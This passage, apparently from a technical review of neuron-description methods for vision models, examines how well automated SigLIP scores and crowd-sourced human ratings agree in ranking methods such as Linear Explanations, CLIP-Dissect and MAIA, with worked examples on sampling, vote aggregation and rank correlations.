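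Colin and colleagues scored the written descriptions by their CLIP similarity to crops from the nine top photographs. This score, which they call plausibility, is close to an automated top-image rating and has the same weaknesses. They also measured whether different people wrote similar descriptions. Similar descriptions would show that a feature gives people the same impression, though the impression could be wrong.

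Their results also suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide. On average, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5, but these features had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between descriptions. Across the six models, confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the plausibility score, although six models are too few for a reliable estimate.

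A control experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the older task in which people predict which of two new images strongly activates a unit. Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating example images with ones from the middle of the activation range, which should reveal little about what the unit detects. Participants were still right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could apparently rule out an answer by learning what the unit does not respond to, so choosing correctly is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears.

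Researchers could adapt the clicking task to test labels. Participants would see the label instead of the top images and heatmaps, and would click where they expected the feature to respond or say that it would not respond. If people did much better with the images than with the label, the feature would be understandable but badly labelled.

### A "dog" feature that responds to leashes

In a hypothetical example, a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP has a feature that outputs 1 for any image with a leash and 0 for everything else. Of 10,000 probe images, 600 show dogs, 150 show leashes, and 120 show both. The other 30 leashes are attached to cats or toddlers, or hang in shops. The ten images chosen to label the feature all happen to show dogs on leashes. A labelling model is likely to label the feature "dog", because the dog is the largest thing in each picture.

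The table compares three labels, assuming raters and simulators make no mistakes. The generation score is the AUC against ordinary photographs, and the generator puts leashes on dogs as often as they appear in the probe images.

| Label | Top-image rating | Recall | Precision | Simulation correlation | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| dog on a leash | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
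| leash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The top-image rating doesn't distinguish between the labels. Precision shows that "dog" is a poor label, since four in five dogs don't activate the feature. The correlation of 0.38 may not seem suspicious by itself, because even good description methods average about that on hidden neurons. If the generator put a leash on every dog, the generation score for "dog" would rise from 0.59 to 0.99.

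The wrong label matters when someone relies on it to examine a classifier. Suppose a classifier uses CLIP's features to distinguish dogs from wolves. It gives 2 points for the leash feature and 1 point for a feature that responds to any dog-like animal, and it predicts "dog" if the total exceeds 1.5. A dog on a leash gets 3 points, but a dog without a leash gets 1 point, the same as a wolf.

The researcher tests the classifier on 100 wolves and 100 dogs, with 90 of the dogs on leashes. It gets 190 of the 200 right, and all ten mistakes are dogs without leashes. The researcher then reads the labels of the features it uses, "dog" and "dog-like animal", which seem like sensible grounds for recognising a dog. If the first label had been "leash", the researcher could have predicted that the classifier would miss every unleashed dog and mistake a wolf on a leash for a dog. Searching the labels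 for suspicious cues such as leashes, collars or snow would not help either, because no feature is labelled "leash".

Switching the feature off might even seem to confirm the wrong label, because the classifier would stop recognising dogs. Ji and colleagues report a similar result for neuron 39 of ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes. Setting the neuron to zero reduced accuracy mostly for cats and related animals, which fits both "cat" and "cat's eyes" as labels.

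Editing the ten top images would show that the feature responds to the leash rather than the dog, because its activation would drop to 0 without the leash but stay at 1 without the dog. Testing ordinary photographs would take less work and would be enough to reject the label "dog", since the activation would be 0 on each of twenty pictures of dogs without leashes.

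## Whether human and automated scores rank the methods alike

A person can reject one bad label by looking at twenty photographs, but a network can have thousands of units, and nobody will check them all by hand. Researchers have to pick a description method and trust it, so they need to know which methods are best. Ranking the methods with human raters costs far more than ranking them with a program, but the automated ranking is good enough only if it agrees with the human one.

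The most direct evidence comes from the final version of the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues, presented at CVPR 2026. They scored five methods with human raters and with SigLIP. Both scores are correlations between a neuron's activations and a concept vector, and they differ only in whether people or SigLIP supplied the vector's values. A disagreement therefore can't come from using two different measures, as it can when a top-image rating is compared with a generation score. The researchers chose correlation because their work on sanity checks had shown that it penalises both labels that are too general and labels that are too specific.

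### The design of the crowd study

The study covers 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 in the last layer of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Both networks were trained on ImageNet. Five methods each described all 200 neurons, producing 1,000 descriptions. The methods were Linear Explanations (the SigLIP version), CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. Linear Explanations normally gives a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one.

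Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a description alongside 15 images and selected the images that showed the concept. For each description, three workers judged each of 180 images from the ImageNet validation set. These 540 judgments cost $2.16 per description, and the whole study cost $2,160. All workers were in the United States and had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

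An earlier version from June 2025 used two raters and 90 images per description, and its figures differ from the final ones.

### Choosing which images to show

With only 180 of 50,000 images, the result depends heavily on which images are chosen. Let āᵢ and c̄ᵢ be the neuron's activation and the concept entry for image i, each standardized by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of āᵢc̄ᵢ over all N images. For a rare concept, nearly all of that average comes from a few images, and a random sample may contain none of them.

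Importance sampling draws the influential images more often and then gives each of them less weight. The ideal probability of drawing an image is proportional to the size of āᵢc̄ᵢ. Since c̄ᵢ is unknown until people have judged the image, Oikarinen and colleagues use SigLIP's estimate ĉᵢ, standardised like the others, and mix in some purely random sampling:

$$q_i=(1-\gamma)\frac{|\bar a_i\,\hat c_i|}{\sum_j|\bar a_j\,\hat c_j|}+\frac{\gamma}{N},\qquad \gamma=0.2$$

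They then estimate the correlation from the n sampled images S, using the raters' answers for c̄ᵢ:

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

The fraction in the middle is the weight. An image drawn 100 times as often as under random sampling gets a weight of 1/100.

Suppose a neuron labelled "bird" responds equally to flying birds and aeroplanes, but not to perched birds. Of 50,000 images, 250 show flying birds, 250 show aeroplanes and 250 show perched birds. The true correlation between the neuron's responses and the presence of a bird is 0.49. The table assumes that SigLIP recognises birds perfectly.

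| Images | Value of āᵢc̄ᵢ | Expected number in a random sample of 180 | Expected number with importance sampling | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying birds | 99 | 0.9 | 139 | 0.0065 |
| Aeroplanes | −1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| Perched birds | −1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| Everything else | 0.01 | 177 | 38 | 4.6 |

A random sample has a 41% chance of including no flying birds, in which case the label would look worthless. If the raters made no mistakes and the means and standard deviations were known, importance sampling would typically give an estimate within about 0.02 of the true value.

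If SigLIP misses a bird, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. A flying bird that SigLIP missed would be drawn about as rarely as an aeroplane and would have the same weight, 0.57. If it were drawn, it would raise the estimated correlation by 99 × 0.57 / 180, or about 0.3.

The gain therefore depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In a simulation without rater mistakes, the researchers compared 180 random images with 180 chosen by importance sampling. For concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly, importance sampling cut the relative error in the correlation from 68% to 9%. For concepts it could barely detect, the error hardly changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%. Choosing images by activation alone worked less well than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling, so researchers who want to choose images without SigLIP could do so with a moderate loss of accuracy.

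### Combining three unreliable answers

The workers erred on about 23% of images in a test with known answers. Majority voting treats two yes votes out of three as a definite yes. This is unreliable when a concept is rare, because the many images without the concept produce many mistaken yes votes.

Bayesian aggregation also considers how likely the image was to show the concept before anyone voted. If y of m raters say yes, each rater errs at rate η, and the prior probability is π, the concept entry becomes

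$$P(\text{concept}\mid y)=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^y\eta^{m-y}+(1-\pi)\,\eta^y(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

The researchers used two kinds of prior. The "uniform" prior is 5% for every image, and varying it between 2% and 20% makes little difference. The SigLIP prior is SigLIP's estimate for the image, so the result mixes human and automated judgment. With η = 0.23 and three raters, the formula gives the following entries.

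| Votes for yes | Uniform prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 1% | SigLIP prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.997 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.73 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |

A score that uses the SigLIP prior is only partly a human score, because SigLIP's estimate has a lot of influence on the result. If the estimated probability is 1%, three yes votes raise the entry only to 0.27. If it is 90%, one yes vote and two no votes lower the entry only to 0.73. Changing SigLIP's estimate from 1% to 90% shifts the odds by a factor of about 890, and changing all three votes from no to yes shifts them by about 1,400.

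Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that importance sampling cuts the number of images needed by a factor of about 13 and that Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they reduce the cost of a study of this size from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

### The automated ranking

Before hiring raters, the researchers scored eight methods by simulation, using SigLIP to predict activations on 10,000 test images. Each description was a single concept. The figures after ± are standard errors.

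| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 ± 0.002 | 0.297 ± 0.004 |
| Linear Explanations (dataset labels) | 0.179 ± 0.002 | 0.270 ± 0.004 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 ± 0.002 | 0.185 ± 0.004 |
| INVERT | 0.187 ± 0.002 | 0.134 ± 0.004 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 ± 0.002 | 0.105 ± 0.003 |
| MAIA | 0.140 ± 0.009 | 0.150 ± 0.021 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 ± 0.002 | 0.034 ± 0.002 |
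| MILAN | 0.092 ± 0.002 | 0.019 ± 0.002 |

MAIA's standard errors are larger because the researchers ran it on only 100 neurons per network. Describing the whole ResNet-50 layer with MAIA would have taken about 255 hours, compared with five minutes for CLIP-Dissect. The researchers ran both language-model methods with different models from those in the original papers, using GPT-4o for MAIA and Llama 3.1 for Describe-and-Dissect.

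The human study included the five methods with the best average scores in this table, counting the two versions of Linear Explanations as one. It left out Network Dissection and MILAN. The scores of these two methods for the transformer may be unfairly low, because both need a grid of activations and these neurons output a single number, which the researchers had to copy across the grid. Network Dissection's vocabulary also lacks many of the animal species that neurons in the late layers of ImageNet networks respond to, and the researchers think it might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes.

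Longer descriptions scored higher in some cases. With several concepts, Linear Explanations rose to 0.377 on ResNet-50 and 0.349 on the transformer. INVERT with three concepts rose to 0.234 on ResNet-50 but fell to 0.110 on the transformer. Raters didn't judge these longer descriptions because each extra concept needs its own set of human labels.

### The human ranking

The table gives the average human scores under both priors.

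| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, uniform prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |
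| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it is the only one of the five methods that fits its descriptions to the whole range of activations. They suggest that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than simpler methods because these two methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific, and because their descriptions vary more in quality. MAIA does sometimes give the best description of a single neuron, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for neuron 1126 in ResNet-50.

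The human scores are lower than the automated ones, particularly with the uniform prior. Rater mistakes probably explain much of the difference, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

The researchers tested whether the lead of Linear Explanations could be due to chance. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

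| Linear Explanations against | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, uniform prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| INVERT | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.020 | < 0.0001 | 0.043 | < 0.0001 |
| MAIA | 0.001 | < 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Every lead is significant at the 5% level except the one over CLIP-Dissect with the uniform prior. On the transformer, that lead is 0.008, about half a standard error of the difference.

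Some of the other p-values look too small. For the lead over INVERT on ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, the published averages and standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.06 in a two-sided test, or 0.03 in a one-sided test, rather than the reported 0.008. The researchers used a test meant for two separate samples. But all five methods described the same neurons, so a paired test, which compares scores neuron by neuron, would have been better. Some neurons are hard for every method to describe, and a paired test would remove that shared variation. This might well make some of the doubtful leads clear.

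### How closely the two rankings agree

Oikarinen and colleagues call the order of the methods "quite consistent" across ways of combining the ratings. This is clearly true of the first-place method, but Spearman correlations between the automated and human rankings show that the order of the rest is less consistent. The study doesn't report these correlations, so they are calculated here from its tables. The last two rows use the human scores from the June 2025 version, whose automated scores were the same.

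| Human scores | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| Uniform prior | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP prior | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Prior from the newer SigLIP 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| June 2025, uniform prior | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| June 2025, SigLIP prior | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On ResNet-50, the methods that swap places between the human and automated rankings are nearly tied. For example, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.004 higher than INVERT with SigLIP but 0.012 lower in the human scores with the SigLIP prior. Neither gap is much more than one standard error of the difference.

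The transformer's lower rank correlation, 0.6, comes from two methods whose human scores are too close to rank reliably. The SigLIP scores placed MAIA third and Describe-and-Dissect fifth, while the human scores with the uniform prior placed them the other way round. Those two human scores differ by only 0.013, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.018, so the raters' order for the bottom three places is close to random.

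Such rankings are unstable, as the two versions of the study show. With the uniform prior, the human rankings from June 2025 and from the final study agree at 0.9 for ResNet-50 and 0.6 for the transformer. SigLIP's ranking agrees with the final human ranking at the same two values. An automated score can't be expected to match human scores more closely than they match each other, so SigLIP's 0.6 for the transformer is weak evidence against it.

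The high correlations are also weak evidence that human and automated scores rank the methods alike. With five methods, 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so one that high would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.6 or more would arise 17.5% of the time, in 21 of the 120 orders.

The choice of methods also affects the correlation. If the raters had also judged Network Dissection and MILAN, and had put them last in the same order as SigLIP did, the correlation would have risen from 0.6 to 0.86 with the first five rankings unchanged. Including a few obviously weak methods makes almost any two scores appear to agree. This study left them out to save money, which makes the test harder but also means the raters could not show that SigLIP had underrated one of them.

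### SigLIP's part in the human scores

A more serious objection is that the two rankings are not independent. SigLIP models do five jobs in this study:

- They supply the concept labels that Linear Explanations uses to write its descriptions.
- They produce the automated scores.
- Those scores decide which methods the raters see.
- They guide the choice of images.
- They provide the SigLIP prior.

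The researchers used a larger model to produce the automated scores than to choose the images and supply the prior, but the two models may still make some of the same mistakes.

The choice of images is the least concern, because the weights correct for it on average. The prior matters much more. On the transformer, with the same votes, switching from the uniform prior to the SigLIP prior increases the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect from 0.008 to 0.088. It also moves MAIA from last place to third, its place in SigLIP's ranking, and raises the rank agreement from 0.6 to 1.0. This perfect agreement should not count as independent confirmation, because the human ranking now relies partly on SigLIP.

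The SigLIP prior reduced the error in the validation test on ten neurons with known ImageNet concepts. It also raised scores for descriptions that SigLIP didn't help to write. MAIA doesn't use SigLIP, yet its score on the transformer more than doubled, as did that of Linear Explanations. On ResNet-50, INVERT gained 51% and Linear Explanations 43%. INVERT's labels are plain class names and broader categories, which SigLIP usually recognises well. Describe-and-Dissect gained little on either network, perhaps because SigLIP is less reliable on that method's free-text phrases. These results could mean that the prior favours recognisable wording or that it removes rater noise from the scores of the better descriptions.

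The version of Linear Explanations that uses dataset labels writes its descriptions without SigLIP. In the automated scores, it still beat CLIP-Dissect easily on the transformer, 0.270 to 0.185, but fell slightly behind CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on ResNet-50. So how the method fits descriptions may account for most of its advantage on the transformer, while its advantage on ResNet-50 depends on SigLIP. That could be because SigLIP can label images with more concepts than the dataset has, or because the same mistakes affect both the writing and the scoring of descriptions. Human ratings could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but raters did not judge the label-based version.

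The best reply to the objection is that Linear Explanations also leads when the votes are counted without SigLIP. Under majority vote, it scored 0.122 on ResNet-50, ahead of INVERT at 0.098, and 0.121 on the transformer, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 0.104. These leads are modest compared with the standard errors of 0.010 to 0.016, but they appear on both networks.

The researchers also ran a test that used neither raters nor SigLIP scores. They took classes from other datasets and, for each class, picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name. They measured how well that neuron's activations separated images of the class from other images. If the descriptions are good, the chosen neurons should detect their classes well. The table gives the average AUC for the four methods tested.

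| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations ranks first on each dataset, though by only 0.001 on Places365. The order of the other methods changes between datasets. Like other scores based on inverse AUC, this test barely penalises labels that are too specific. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a few chance matches could change its averages.

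These results make it likely that Linear Explanations is the best of the five methods, at least on late layers of ImageNet networks, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

### When human ratings are worth paying for

In the validation test on ten neurons, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description combined with the uniform prior, or 100 combined with the SigLIP prior. At $0.004 per rating, those ratings cost $3.20 and $0.40 per description. Running SigLIP over the whole probe dataset took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results could be reused for every description.

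| Human ratings per description | Most accurate approach |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 100 | SigLIP alone |
| About 100 to 1,000 | Human ratings with the SigLIP prior |
| More than about 1,000 | Human ratings with the uniform prior |

The main study collected 540 ratings per description. By this comparison, its human scores with the uniform prior were less accurate than SigLIP alone. The researchers' other estimates fit that conclusion. They expected an error of around 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior, and they estimated that SigLIP's error was about 15% higher than the human study's. If that difference is relative, SigLIP's error would be about 23%, which is lower than the 25% expected with the uniform prior.

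So when SigLIP and the raters disagree about the transformer, the raters aren't necessarily right. But the ten test neurons had clear ImageNet concepts, such as animal species, which SigLIP recognises easily. A description like "dense branches" or "weighted axis" might be harder for SigLIP than for a person, in which case fewer human ratings would be needed to beat it. The thresholds in the table are best read as applying to simple object names. For stranger descriptions, researchers would need to repeat the comparison on a small sample with careful human labels.

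### Why single descriptions are harder to compare

A researcher who wants to trust SigLIP's score for one particular neuron needs agreement on single descriptions, and rater noise limits how much of it any study can observe. If two scores have independent errors, their observed correlation across descriptions is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_a}$$

where R_h and R_a are the reliabilities of the human and automated scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between descriptions instead of error. Even a flawless automated score can't correlate with the human scores at more than √R_h.

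The crowd study's figures give a rough idea of this limit. For Linear Explanations on ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, the standard error of 0.011 over 100 neurons implies that the scores of individual neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.11. How much of this variation is error depends on how the 25% from the validation test applies to these scores.

| Assumption about the error | Typical error per description | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
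|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the average score of 0.126 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Same absolute size as for a test neuron with a true correlation of 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The true value could lie anywhere between these rows. Rater mistakes don't shrink in proportion to the score, so the first row is probably too optimistic. If a study found a correlation of 0.4 between human and SigLIP scores for single neurons, the SigLIP scores could be poor, or they could be nearly perfect and the human scores noisy. Collecting two separate sets of human ratings for the same descriptions would show which is the case, because the correlation between the two sets estimates R_h.

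Averaging over 100 neurons cuts the error to a tenth of that for a single description, or between 0.003 and 0.01. Several of the gaps between methods are larger than this, at 0.02 or more.

The formula assumes that the errors in the human and automated scores are independent. This doesn't hold when the human scores use the SigLIP prior, because SigLIP's mistakes then enter both scores. A fair test of agreement on single descriptions would use the uniform prior. It could use the 1,000 descriptions in the crowd study, since raters have marked images for each of them and SigLIP can score them all.

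Other work offers partial evidence. FIND's human judges and trained evaluator agreed closely on single functions, but their test was easy and didn't involve images. The automated measure by Zimmermann and colleagues agrees with people about single vision units, but it doesn't score descriptions. Researchers have also gathered more than 130,000 human responses on 767 units in nine networks, or about 170 per unit. That should make the human scores reliable, but the participants weren't given descriptions to judge either.

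### Generation scores and human ratings

The crowd study did not include generation scores. Bai and colleagues came close to comparing the two by collecting human ratings of descriptions chosen with generated images, but the ratings differed too little to show whether people prefer the descriptions that score higher with generated images.

Results can also be compared across studies. The crowd study and the evaluation of LINE by Zaigrajew and colleagues both include CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. The LINE evaluation reports generation scores on four ResNets. The Spearman correlations below are again calculated from the published averages.

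| Generation score | Human scores on ResNet-50, uniform prior | Human scores on ResNet-50, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MAD | 1.0 | −0.5 |

With three methods, a single swap can lower the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so these values mean very little. The two studies also used different neurons, vocabularies and networks, which can change a ranking even when the type of score stays the same. For example, in the crowd study's SigLIP simulation on ResNet-50, the order was CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect. The order was reversed in the LINE evaluation's SigLIP simulation, although INVERT and CLIP-Dissect were practically tied.

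If MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect lost ground in the crowd study because their labels were too specific, as Oikarinen and colleagues suggest, both methods should rank higher on generation scores than they did with the human raters, since generation scores hardly penalise such labels. Scoring the same 1,000 descriptions with generated images would test this. At the speed Kopf and colleagues report for *CoSy*, it would take about 67 hours on three graphics processors.
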